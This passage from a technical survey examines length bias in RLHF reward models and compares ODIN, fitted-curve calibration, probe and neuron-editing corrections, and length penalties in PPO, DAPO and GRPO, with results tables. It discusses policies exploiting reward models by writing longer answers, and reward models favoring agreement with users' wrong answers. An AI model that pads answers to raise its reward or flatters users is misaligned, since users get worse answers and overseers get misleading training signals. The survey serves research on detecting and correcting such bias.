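| Gemma2-9B, fitted curve | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 54% |

Fitting a curve changed the rankings much more than ODIN did, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. Zhao and colleagues regard the nearly equal accuracies on the two kinds of pairs as a sign that the reward model no longer uses the shortcut. They may be right, but a reward model that penalizes length could produce the same pattern if longer answers are more often the better ones. The Gemma model picks the longer answer less often than the annotators did, so some overcorrection is possible.

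The results for policies don't depend on that interpretation. Zhao and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of eight samples and to relabel 8,000 preference pairs for DPO. GPT-4 then compared the resulting answers with those of the starting model on AlpacaEval's instructions.

| | Ordinary: LC | Ordinary: raw | ODIN: LC | ODIN: raw | Fitted curve: LC | Fitted curve: raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
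| Qwen, best of 8 | 68.3% | 73.8% | 71.4% | 75.6% | 72.6% | 76.4% |
| Gemma, best of 8 | 62.9% | 65.8% | 63.5% | 65.2% | 66.7% | 67.8% |
| Qwen, DPO | 58.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% | 63.2% | 62.2% | 67.3% |
| Gemma, DPO | 57.4% | 59.8% | 58.0% | 61.2% | 59.5% | 61.6% |

The fitted curve has the highest win rate in every row, with and without length control. LC win rates can overrate short answers, so it matters that the raw win rates agree. The margins over ODIN range from 0.4 to 4.2 points, and the smallest mean little, because a win rate over 805 instructions has a standard error of up to about 1.7 points. With training on a larger mixture of preference data, the selected answers were only 2% shorter than with the ordinary reward model, but the raw win rate rose from 68.7% to 71.7%. This is some evidence that the method does more than shorten answers.

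The curve's contribution to the improvement is less clear. When Zhao and colleagues replaced f with a straight line, the LC win rate for Qwen with best-of-eight was 71.7%, less than a percentage point below the full method. Correlation doesn't depend on a line's slope or intercept, so this version just penalizes the correlation between reward and length. ODIN puts the same constraint on its quality head, but it also has a length head to absorb the effect of length. The straight-line version still did as well as ODIN, which had 71.4%. In this one comparison, neither the nonlinear fit nor ODIN's discarded length head added much to a plain correlation penalty. A polynomial, which can also fit a curve, did worse than the ordinary reward model, at 67.1%, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain why.

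With this method, the 938 training steps take about 32 minutes instead of 43, because updating f takes little compute. But only 589 of these steps update the reward model, and the pairs used to update f aren't reused for it. The small loss of accuracy could therefore come partly from less training.

### When the prompt calls for length

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the right correlation between length and preference may not be zero. People often rate a thorough explanation above a vague one, and some prompts explicitly ask for detail. Bu and colleagues had already objected that removing all influence of length reduces accuracy, because people sometimes want a longer answer.

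The design of ODIN can produce such a loss even when the original data contain no length bias. Suppose annotators care only about correct facts, and having more facts is worth 1.39 points. The longer answer has more facts in 75% of pairs. A score that counted facts would correlate with length, which the length loss forbids. Training can satisfy every loss by splitting the score like this:

| | Quality head | Length head | Sum |
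|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer has more facts | +0.69 | +0.69 | +1.39 |
| Shorter answer has more facts | −2.08 | +0.69 | −1.39 |
| Equal facts | −0.69 | +0.69 | 0 |

Each number is the longer answer's lead over the shorter one. The sum is exactly what the annotators' preferences imply, so the problem does not show up in the ranking loss. But when developers discard the length head, they also remove a correction that the quality head needed, and an answer then scores 0.69 points lower than a shorter one with the same facts. This assumes that the length loss removes the correlation within pairs, which ODIN's pooled version may not do.

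Bu and colleagues respond by keeping the length head. As Lamparth and colleagues describe the method, called ALBM, it uses two heads like ODIN but adds the length score back with a weight that depends on the prompt. In outline, the reward is

R(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + w(x) · r_L(x, y)

A component that analyzes the prompt learns the weight w(x). For a question about a date, the weight can be close to zero, so a longer answer gains nothing from its length. For a request to explain photosynthesis in detail, the weight can be larger. The method reduces reliance on length on average but, by design, keeps it for prompts that seem to need a longer answer.

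Weighting length by a prompt-dependent w(x) can recover information that ODIN discards. Suppose half of the prompts ask for explanations, and the longer answer wins 80% of those comparisons, while length makes no difference on the other half. If the quality head can't distinguish the answers, ODIN is right 50% of the time on both halves. A reward with a suitable weight is right 80% of the time on the explanations and 65% overall. The policy can't raise w(x) by changing how it writes, because the weight depends only on the prompt.

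The weight on length is learned from the same preference labels as the rest of the reward model. A positive weight is justified if annotators chose longer explanations because they contained more. But annotators who skimmed the explanations and took length as a sign of effort would produce the same labels, and the method would then learn to reward padding on those prompts. Higher accuracy on held-out labels isn't evidence for either case, because annotators with the same habits produced those labels.

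A weight also doesn't specify how much length is enough. ODIN trains its length head's output to increase with the number of tokens. If the adaptive method's head does the same, an 800-token explanation earns a larger bonus than a 400-token one, even if 400 tokens covered everything the user wanted. Preference pairs contain only lengths that people or earlier models wrote, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a policy writes longer responses.

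## Correcting reward scores after the model is trained

Balancing the data and adding a length head both require training the reward model. Developers who use a published reward model often can't train it, because they lack its preference data or the computing budget. They can still correct the scores it has produced, or alter its internal calculations while it scores an answer, without changing its weights.

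### Subtracting a fitted curve

Huang and colleagues correct the finished scores. They assume that a reward is the sum of an answer's quality and a bonus that depends only on its length:

R(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(len(y))

Neither part can be observed separately. But averaging over many answers of the same length ℓ gives

E[R | len = ℓ] = E[q | len = ℓ] + b(ℓ)

If answers of every length are equally good on average, the average reward at each length is the bonus b plus the average quality, which is constant. Subtracting the average reward for an answer's length from its score therefore removes the bonus. It also removes the constant, but this doesn't matter because only differences between rewards count.

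A dataset may contain few answers of exactly 1,437 characters, so the average has to draw on answers of similar length. The method does this with locally weighted regression, in a standard version called LOWESS. For each answer i, it works as follows:

1. Select the fraction f of all scored answers that are closest to answer i in length.
2. Give each selected answer j the weight (1 − (d_ij / d_i)³)³, where d_ij is its difference in length from answer i and d_i is the largest such difference in the selection. An answer half as far away as the farthest gets a weight of 0.67, and one 90% as far gets 0.02.
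3. Fit a weighted straight line of reward on length, and read off its value at the length of answer i.
4. Refit several times with less weight on outliers. An answer drops out if it lies more than six times as far from the curve as the median answer.
5. Subtract the final value from the reward of answer i.

Each answer gets its own line, so the resulting curve can bend, whereas a fixed penalty per word would give a straight line. Huang and colleagues set f to one third for their large datasets and 0.9 for a small one. Correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on a single processor.

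Unlike AlpacaEval's regression, this correction can be applied without knowing which model wrote an answer, and it preserves the difference in score between two answers of the same length. It can therefore supply a training reward. It also works on an automatic judge that compares answers in pairs. Huang and colleagues converted GPT-4's win probabilities back into log-odds, fitted those against the difference in length, and subtracted the fit. The resulting ranking of models agreed with Chatbot Arena about as well as the ranking by length-controlled win rate did.

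### Three assumptions

The derivation relies on three assumptions:

- Independence: for any two lengths, the true difference in quality between answers of those lengths averages zero.
- Sufficient density: the dataset contains enough answers around every length.
- Lipschitz continuity: the bonus changes gradually, so answers of similar length get similar bonuses.

With hundreds of thousands of scored answers, density and continuity are mild requirements. Independence is a much stronger one, because it implies that 400-word answers are on average no better than 100-word answers. If the longer answers do contain more correct facts, the curve includes the value of those facts and the correction deducts it.

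Huang and colleagues call this assumption critical and note that it fails when every prompt in a set asks for the shortest possible answer. For such cases they multiply the curve by a constant γ before subtracting it, so that γ = 0.5 removes half of it. But to choose γ well, a developer has to know how quality depends on length, which was the original problem.

### Accuracy on RewardBench

Huang and colleagues fitted a curve relating reward to length and used it to correct the published scores of 33 reward models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of answers. The mean absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. A fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character only reduced it to 0.209, partly because it made some models' scores favor short answers. Because the curve was fitted to the same answers it corrected, the low correlation shows that the curve fitted well,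 but not that the corrected scores are better.

Accuracy is a more meaningful test. The calibration alone raised it by 2.93 points on average, and a variant that applied the fixed penalty first raised it by 3.11. Five models lost accuracy with the calibration alone, but by about one point at most. The extra gain from the penalty is puzzling, because locally fitted lines should absorb any linear penalty and the subtraction should then cancel it. On AlpacaEval, the same combination made the scores of seven out of eight reward models more gameable than the calibration alone did.

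RewardBench also favors this kind of correction. A rule that always picks the shorter answer is right 60% of the time, and 90% on the hard chat questions. The independence assumption is therefore false on this benchmark, and any method that moves a reward model towards shorter answers is likely to gain accuracy. Accuracy was highest at γ = 1.4, which subtracts more than the whole curve and leaves a preference for brevity. It is unclear how much of the three-point gain would remain on a benchmark where short and long answers win equally often.

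The method can also correct for formatting. Fitting the curve to the number of list items instead of length raised accuracy by 1.86 points. Correcting for both length and formatting raised it by 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone, possibly because the two features overlap and the method does not account for that.

### Policies trained on corrected scores

Huang and colleagues tested the corrected rewards in training. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they paired the highest-scoring of five answers with the lowest-scoring, then trained policies on these pairs with DPO.

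| Policy and reward model | LC win rate, original | LC win rate, corrected | Characters, original | Characters, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 41.8% | 51.4% | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 41.0% | 50.5% | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 62.8% | 69.5% | 2,365 | 1,798 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 63.2% | 70.5% | 2,106 | 1,780 |

With the correction, the LC win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 7 to 10 points and the answers became 15% to 24% shorter. Outside AlpacaEval, DPO on the original rewards had lowered the policies' average score on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, in one case from 63.7 to 55.3. The correction made these drops smaller.

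LC win rates can overrate concise answers, so raw win rates are needed as a check. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports raw win rates from a later replication, which trained the same two policies with the same method, using FsfairX and a smaller GRM with 2 billion parameters.

| Policy and reward model | LC, original | LC, corrected | Raw, original | Raw, corrected | Characters, original | Characters, corrected |
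|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 37.8% | 43.1% | 49.7% | 47.1% | 2,368 | 1,929 |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM 2B | 37.5% | 39.8% | 47.5% | 47.6% | 2,193 | 2,119 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 55.3% | 60.6% | 58.6% | 51.3% | 1,931 | 1,522 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM 2B | 58.8% | 59.9% | 57.2% | 55.6% | 1,779 | 1,659 |

The LC win rate rose in every row, but by less than in the original experiment, and the raw win rate fell in three of the four rows. MT-Bench ratings also fell slightly in three rows. A judge biased toward long answers will score shorter ones lower even if they are equally good, so the lower raw win rates don't prove that the answers got worse. But for the Gemma policy trained with FsfairX, the raw win rate fell by seven points while the LC win rate rose by five, and it is unclear from these figures whether its answers improved.

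### Corrected scores under best-of-N

In 2026, Lamparth and colleagues tested the calibration under best-of-N. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval instructions and 807 school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. Each of five reward models then selected the answer it scored highest, with and without the calibration. The team took the curves from separate prompts and used the original method's settings.

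On AlpacaEval, the method reduced the pooled correlation between reward and length, which is the measure it targets, from an average of 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value. The results were quite different within prompts, where best-of-N selection happens. The LC win rate in the table compares the answers picked with the correction against those picked without it, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval: within-prompt correlation | AlpacaEval: LC win rate | GSM8K: within-prompt correlation | GSM8K: accuracy |
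|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

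After the correction, the four newer models all had a negative correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval, and three of them were further from zero than before. On GSM8K, all five models had a positive correlation, and the four newer ones were further from zero than before. The correction therefore made the newer models favor shorter answers on AlpacaEval and longer answers on GSM8K. Only the older model, which strongly favored longer answers before the correction, moved closer to zero on both.

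The effects on the chosen answers were small. On AlpacaEval, two reward models picked slightly worse answers with the correction, two picked slightly better ones, and one hardly changed. The clearest loss was a 3.6-point drop in GSM8K accuracy for the AllenAI model. Average accuracy over the five models fell from 62.1% to 61.2%. Picking one answer out of 64 only roughly approximates training a policy. The test was also not neutral, since the experiment also appears in the paper by Fein and colleagues, which has the same two lead authors and proposes a rival method.

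### Why pooling fails

A correction can remove the pooled correlation and still strengthen the preference for length within each prompt. Consider two prompts with two answers each:

| Answer | Words | Reward | Reward after pooled correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, short | 100 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Prompt A, long | 200 | 3 | 2.9 |
| Prompt B, short | 300 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Prompt B, long | 400 | 2 | 2.3 |

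Within each prompt, the reward rises by 0.010 points per word. But prompt B has longer answers and lower rewards than prompt A, so a straight line fitted to all four answers slopes down by 0.002 points per word. The correction treats this downward slope as a penalty on length and adds 0.002 points per word to cancel it. This makes the pooled correlation exactly zero but raises the slope within each prompt from 0.010 to 0.012. Best-of-N still picks the longer answer, now by a wider margin.

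For a linear correction, the size of the error has a simple formula. Let s_w be the slope within prompts, s_b the slope across the prompts' averages, and v the share of the variation in length that occurs within prompts. Then

pooled slope = v · s_w + (1 − v) · s_b

slope within prompts after the correction = (1 − v) · (s_w − s_b)

In the example, v is 0.2, s_w is 0.010 and s_b is −0.005, which gives 0.8 × 0.015 = 0.012. The correction works fully only if the two slopes are equal or if all the variation in length is within prompts. Fitting a curve instead of a line can't solve this problem, because the fit still uses only length and reward, not the prompt.

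The sign of the error depends on which slope is larger. If prompts that call for long answers also tend to get higher rewards, s_b exceeds s_w, and the correction subtracts too much. With s_w = 0.005 and s_b = 0.010, for example, the slope within prompts becomes −0.004. This may have happened on AlpacaEval. On GSM8K, harder problems probably lead to longer solutions that are more often wrong, which would make s_b negative, as in the table. Both explanations are guesses based on the signs of the results.

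The example also shows a gap in the method's assumptions. Suppose the two answers to each prompt are equally good. The independence assumption, which Huang and colleagues state for pairs of answers to the same prompt, then holds exactly. The whole slope of 0.010 is length bias, which the correction should remove but instead increases. Because the curve uses averages over all prompts, the method also needs the prompts to have the same average reward at every length.

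This helps explain why the results differ. FsfairX also strongly preferred longer answers to the same prompt, so a pooled curve at least adjusted scores in the right direction, and policies trained on the corrected scores wrote less. The newer models' pooled correlation with length looked serious on average, but they had little preference for length among answers to the same prompt, so the curve mostly removed differences between prompts.

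One remedy is to subtract each prompt's average reward and average length before fitting. In the example, this gives a slope of 0.010, and correcting the rewards with that slope leaves no preference for length on either prompt. Lamparth and colleagues recommend this kind of centered correction, although they did not use it in their best-of-N experiment. It requires several scored answers per prompt, which best-of-N and most training methods produce anyway. It does not address the remaining problem, which is that the longer answer to a prompt may really be better.

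### Removing a direction inside the network

Fein and colleagues look for a direction in the reward model's feature vector, h, that represents verbosity, and then remove that direction from h. They call the method mechanistic reward shaping.

To find the direction, they collect correct solutions to GSM8K problems and have a language model rewrite each one to be much wordier. They average h over the wordy versions, subtract its average over the concise ones, and scale the difference to length one. The result is the probe, p. When the reward model scores a new answer, they replace h with

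h′ = h − (p · h) p

The product p · h measures how verbose the answer looks to the model. If the score is an ordinary weighted sum W · h, the corrected reward is

W · h′ = W · h − (p · h)(W · p)

The deduction depends on how verbose the answer looks and how strongly verbosity affects the reward model's score. If W · p is negative, as in a model that penalizes verbosity, the same formula adds points instead. Each problem contributes both a wordy and a concise solution, so differences between problems cancel when the averages are subtracted, which avoids the pooling error.

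Fein and colleagues ran their test, which uses both concise and wordy correct solutions, before and after this correction. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution higher than the wrong one.

| Reward model | Concise: before | Concise: after | Wordy: before | Wordy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
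| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |

The probe corrected errors caused by favoring length and by penalizing it. The older model's 83.7% accuracy on wordy solutions had come entirely from its preference for length, and fell to about chance after the correction. The AllenAI model had penalized wordy solutions so heavily that it was right only 56.2% of the time, and the correction restored most of the lost accuracy.

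Outside mathematics, on RewardBench 2, average accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The AllenAI model's pooled correlation between reward and length rose there from 0.37 to 0.44. If the goal is zero correlation, the probe made that model worse, but removing a penalty on long answers would be expected to raise the correlation.

In the best-of-N experiment, Fein and colleagues built new probes for AlpacaEval from the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each prompt. The average within-prompt correlation between length and reward fell in absolute value from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.007 on GSM8K. Four reward models picked better AlpacaEval answers with the probe than without it, with length-controlled win rates between 51.5% and 54.4%. The AllenAI model picked worse answers, with a win rate of 46.2%, although its correlation had moved almost to zero. On GSM8K,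 the older model's accuracy rose by 3.6 points, and the other models' accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points.

A probe built from the longest and shortest answers may well capture more than verbosity. If the longest answers to a prompt are also the most complete, the probe's direction partly represents completeness, and removing it also removes some of the reward for completeness. The GSM8K probe has less of this problem because its wordy and concise solutions reach the same correct result.

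### Biases that one direction does not capture

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove biases other than length in this way. All five reward models gave lower scores to answers that opened with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer began like this, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. After the researchers removed a direction for hedging, accuracy fell by no more than about two points for any model. Probes also reduced bias from an answer's position in a list of options, though for some models the improvement was not significant.

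Agreement with the user was harder to correct. A reward model should favor agreement only when the user is right, but the same direction seems to account for agreement whether the user is right or wrong. Removing that direction from the AllenAI model reduced its endorsement of users' wrong answers on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 50% to 36%. It also reduced useful agreement, in which a correct suggestion from the user led the model to an answer it would otherwise have missed, from 83% to 37%. On multiple-choice versions of GSM8K problems, endorsement of wrong answers rose from 76% to 89%.

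A separate test shows why length is easier to correct than harmful agreement. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell wordy from concise answers using the vector h, removed the direction it relied on, and trained a second classifier on what was left. They scored the classifiers by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the AllenAI model, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so one direction contained nearly all the information about verbosity. For the smallest Skywork model, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so a reward could still respond to length after the correction. A classifier trained to tell harmful from useful agreement had an AUC of 0.49 to 0.77 before any removal, depending on the reward model, so there was no clear direction to remove.

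### Editing individual neurons

In April 2026, Shinoda and colleagues proposed a correction that changes the values of individual neurons, the numbers that a network computes in each of its layers. They ran 500 RewardBench examples through a reward model and recorded every neuron's value at the last token. They correlated these values with five features of the answer: its length, the number of paragraphs, the share of its words that also appear in the prompt, the number of exclamation marks, and the amount of bold text. For each feature, they selected the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations. When the model scores a new answer, the method sets these neurons to their median values.

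The reasoning is the same as for AlpacaEval's controlled direct effect. The selected neurons act as the mediator, and fixing them at the same values for both answers should block the path from length to reward. This works only if the path runs through those neurons and they carry no other information. The correlations are also pooled over prompts, so a neuron that responds to question type could be selected because some types get longer answers.

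RM-Bench provides a direct comparison with the fitted curve. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in its "easy" pairs and the plainer style in its "hard" pairs. In "normal" pairs, both answers have the same style.

| Accuracy | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, original | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, fitted curve | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| FsfairX, edited neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |
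| GRM 2B, original | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| GRM 2B, fitted curve | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| GRM 2B, edited neurons | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% |

A reward model that scores well on easy pairs because it prefers elaborate answers should lose that advantage when the bias is removed. Shinoda and colleagues nevertheless treat the fitted curve's losses on easy pairs as a drawback that their method avoids. An unbiased model would be about equally accurate on easy and hard pairs. The fitted curve almost achieved this for GRM, with 69.5% and 67.0%, but overcorrected for FsfairX. Editing neurons narrowed the gap only from 41 to 39 points for GRM and slightly widened it for FsfairX, from 39 to 40.

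The other measurements gave similar results. On RewardBench pairs in which the shorter answer was better, editing neurons raised accuracy by only 0.1 points for both models. Where the better answer had fewer paragraphs, accuracy fell by 1.1 points for GRM and 0.7 for FsfairX. Accuracy rose slightly in the tests for word overlap and, with FsfairX, for exclamation marks. When the edited models labeled new preference pairs, the share in which the longer answer won fell from 55% to 52% for GRM and stayed at 63% for FsfairX. The search for the best settings had selected about 21,500 neurons in GRM but only 1,900 in FsfairX, which may explain the difference.

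Policies trained on those labels still did somewhat better. LC win rates rose by 0.4 to 4.4 points across all four combinations of policy and reward model, and raw win rates rose in three. The answers stayed about as long as before. With FsfairX, a weaker preference for length can't explain the gains of 1.5 to 2.4 points, because the labels favored longer answers as often as they had without the edit. Either the neurons affected something else that matters for quality, or the gains are partly chance, since they are not much larger than the sampling error of a win rate over 805 instructions.

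## Penalizing length during reinforcement learning

Developers can also leave the reward model as it is and penalize the policy for length during training. This takes little code and no new preference data, and it works with any reward model. The main difficulty is choosing the size of the penalty. DPO has no separate reward to subtract a penalty from, so its length terms go into the loss instead.

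### A cost per token

The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount for every token:

R′(x, y) = R(x, y) − α · len(y)

*ODIN* compares its two-headed reward model with this penalty, using values of α from 0.000001 to 0.001. The search had to be wide because reward scores have no standard unit. Suppose one reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and another's have one of 5. With α = 0.001, the penalty for an extra 300 tokens is 0.6 standard deviations under the first model and 0.06 under the second.

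Singhal and colleagues had dealt with the difference in scale by tying the penalty to the spread of the rewards:

R′(x, y) = R(x, y) + (1 − len(y)/N) · σ

Here σ is a moving average of the rewards' standard deviation within a batch. They set N close to the starting model's average length, at 100 tokens for WebGPT, 200 for Stack and 50 for RLCD. An answer of N tokens keeps its original reward, a shorter one gets a bonus, and every further N tokens lowers the reward by one standard deviation.

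This solves the problem of units, but the *ODIN* researchers point out that the right coefficient also depends on how closely reward follows length. To bring the correlation between reward and length to zero, α has to equal the slope of reward on length:

α* = Cov(R, len) / Var(len) = ρ · σ_R / σ_len

This slope changes during training because the policy's answers change. For example, if σ_R stays at 1, an early correlation ρ of 0.7 and a length standard deviation of 35 tokens give an α* of 0.02. If the policy later writes long answers to everything, ρ drops to 0.2, and the standard deviation rises to 50 tokens, then α* falls to 0.004. A coefficient of 0.02 would then be five times too large, and the policy would earn reward for cutting useful content. Singhal's formula with N = 100 applies a penalty of 0.01 per token throughout, which is half of the early α* and two and a half times the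 later one.

The numbers are invented, but such a drop is plausible. The curve that Zhao, Cai and colleagues fitted to one reward model rises steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattens, so a policy whose responses have already grown long gains little reward from making them longer.

### The interventions of 2023

Singhal and colleagues tested their penalty alongside three other changes to PPO. The first replaced every answer more than 24 tokens longer than N with a random answer from the batch, so those long answers never influenced an update. The second, reward scaling, subtracted a running average from each reward and divided the result by the running standard deviation. The third raised the KL penalty's weight from 0.04 to 0.12, as in their bucket analysis. Win rates in the table are against standard PPO, and a dash marks runs they excluded because the reward failed to rise.

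| | WebGPT: tokens | WebGPT: win rate | Stack: tokens | Stack: win rate | RLCD: tokens | RLCD: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 100 | 42% | 203 | 42% | 59 | 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230 | 50% | 257 | 50% | 94 | 50% |
| Length penalty | – | – | – | – | 72 | 44% |
| Long answers omitted | 127 | 48% | – | – | – | – |
| Reward scaling | 128 | 49% | 249 | 46% | 82 | 41% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 | 45% | 250 | 45% | 97 | 43% |

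The length penalty and the omission of long answers each worked on only one of three datasets. A penalty that applied only beyond a threshold failed in a similar way, and stricter versions were generally worse. In every run that worked, the answers were still longer than the starting model's, and the reward stayed below that of standard PPO. The best result was reward scaling on WebGPT, which removed most of the growth in length and lowered the win rate by only one point. On RLCD, reward scaling lowered it by nine points.

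The failures make sense if the reward models had learned little besides length. On WebGPT, only 2% of standard PPO's gain occurred among answers of similar length, so a penalty that cancels the length bonus leaves the policy with little else to improve. The interventions reduced the policy's gain, but in the runs that worked, length still accounted for about as large a share of it as before.

Another weakness of omitting long answers is that it removes the reward for them without penalizing them, so nothing pushes the policy back toward shorter answers once it reaches the cutoff. On WebGPT, the cutoff was 124 tokens, and the trained policy's answers averaged 127.

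### Comparing policies at every length

A stronger penalty usually gives shorter answers and a lower score, so a single run can't show whether penalties are a good method. The *ODIN* researchers therefore trained many policies with each method and plotted each policy's score against its average answer length. GPT-4 compared the policy's answers to 300 prompts with those of the starting model, and the score was

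win score = 50 + 100 · (wins − losses) / comparisons

A method's Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy beats on both score and length. If three policies score 62 with 240 tokens, 60 with 220 and 58 with 235, the third policy is not on the front because the second is shorter and better. One method beats another if its front is higher, meaning it reaches better scores at the same length.

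For PPO, they planned a grid of three learning rates, four KL weights, three limits on the size of an update, three reward-clipping thresholds and three sizes for the pool of sampled answers. That makes 324 combinations, not all of which they finished. Several settings affected length:

- A higher KL weight prevented excessive growth but also lowered the policy's score.
- PPO clips each update to limit how much it changes the probability of an answer. A tighter limit raised the front by about 2.5 points.
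- Reward clipping replaces any reward above c with c and any below −c with −c, so a policy gains nothing by pushing its score past c with extra length. A well-chosen c helped near the starting length, but c = 1 hindered learning with ReMax.
- A larger pool means that more of the answers come from an older version of the policy. The researchers expected this to reduce exploitation of the reward, but it made answers longer.

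The settings also interacted. With reward clipping on, the KL weight hardly mattered, and update limits of 0.1 and 0.4 both did better than 0.2. The researchers found no simple rule for tuning the settings together.

Adding the per-token penalty raised the Pareto front of quality against length for both PPO and ReMax, but replacing the reward model with ODIN's quality head raised it more. For answers of 210 tokens or more, ODIN's front was higher than that of ordinary reward models with clipping and length penalties combined, even though those baselines used more computing power.

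A front built from many runs tends to include the luckiest ones, and with 300 prompts a win score has a standard error of up to about six points. The penalty contributed more policies than ODIN to their direct comparison and so had more chances to be lucky, which strengthens the result in ODIN's favor. However, the search over α was coarse, with four values for PPO and six for ReMax, and each value stayed fixed during training. A penalty that followed the changing slope might have come closer to ODIN. The researchers suggest that ODIN did better because a linear penalty removes only the linear relation between reward and length, whereas ODIN's rewards also had almost no rank correlation with length.

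### Penalties beyond a threshold

A cost per token also falls on answers that are already short. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training models on mathematics problems, instead penalizes only answers that come close to the maximum length, L_max:

- R_length = 0 if len(y) ≤ L_max − L_cache
- R_length = (L_max − L_cache − len(y)) / L_cache if L_max − L_cache < len(y) ≤ L_max
- R_length = −1 if len(y) > L_max

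The limit was 20,480 tokens and L_cache was 4,096, so the penalty started at 16,384 tokens. The system adds it to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens gets 0.5, and a correct answer at the limit gets 0, which is better than any wrong answer. A learned reward doesn't guarantee this ordering. Depending on the reward's scale, a penalty of up to one point could outweigh every difference in quality or have no effect.

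The main purpose was to reduce noise in the reward. When an answer reached the limit, the system cut it off and penalized it, even if the reasoning up to that point was sound. Ignoring truncated answers in training raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30% to 36%. The soft penalty, added after one other change, raised it from 38% to 41%.

Most recent work on length penalties concerns tasks like these, where a program can check the final answer. Length doesn't affect the checker's result, so the reward has no length bias to remove, and the penalty only saves computing time on reasoning. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou et al., 2026) lists six such formulas, several of which apply only if the answer is correct. One of these adds a bonus proportional to 1 − len(y)/len_max, where len_max is the length of the longest answer to that prompt. A wrong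 answer gets no bonus, so brevity can't make up for an error. A learned reward has no clear boundary between right and wrong to determine which answers get the bonus, and any cutoff would rely on a score that length may already have inflated.

### How the loss itself can favor length

Answers also grow during training on checkable problems, where the reward ignores length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, trace part of this growth to the training loss. They studied group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It samples a group of G answers to each prompt and gives each an advantage:

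A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

An update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers, so each token of answer i has the weight A_i / (G · len(y_i)). Consider a group of two correct and two wrong answers:

| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token, GRPO | Weight per token, DAPO |
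|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.0025 | +0.001 |
| Correct, 400 tokens | +1 | +0.0006 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.0025 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −1 | −0.0006 | −0.001 |

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the weight per token sets how strongly an update raises or lowers the probability of the whole answer. GRPO pushes the short wrong answer down four times as hard as the long one, although both got the same reward. Wrong answers therefore tend to get longer over many updates. Among correct answers, GRPO pushes the short one up harder.

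*DAPO* divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead, which is 1,000 here, so every token has the same weight. Its developers noticed that averaging within each answer punished long stretches of gibberish and repetition too weakly. Liu and colleagues divide by a constant, such as the maximum length. They also drop the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to prompts whose answers get nearly equal rewards. They call the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right".

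In a test on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO kept lengthening answers after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO did not, and its wrong answers were much shorter at similar accuracy. Other measurements show an effect in the same direction, though it may sometimes be small. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers grew from 281 tokens early in GRPO training to 295 later, while correct ones stayed at 212, but the test covered only 100 problems. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the opposing effects of correct and wrong answers on length roughly cancel in GRPO. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens.

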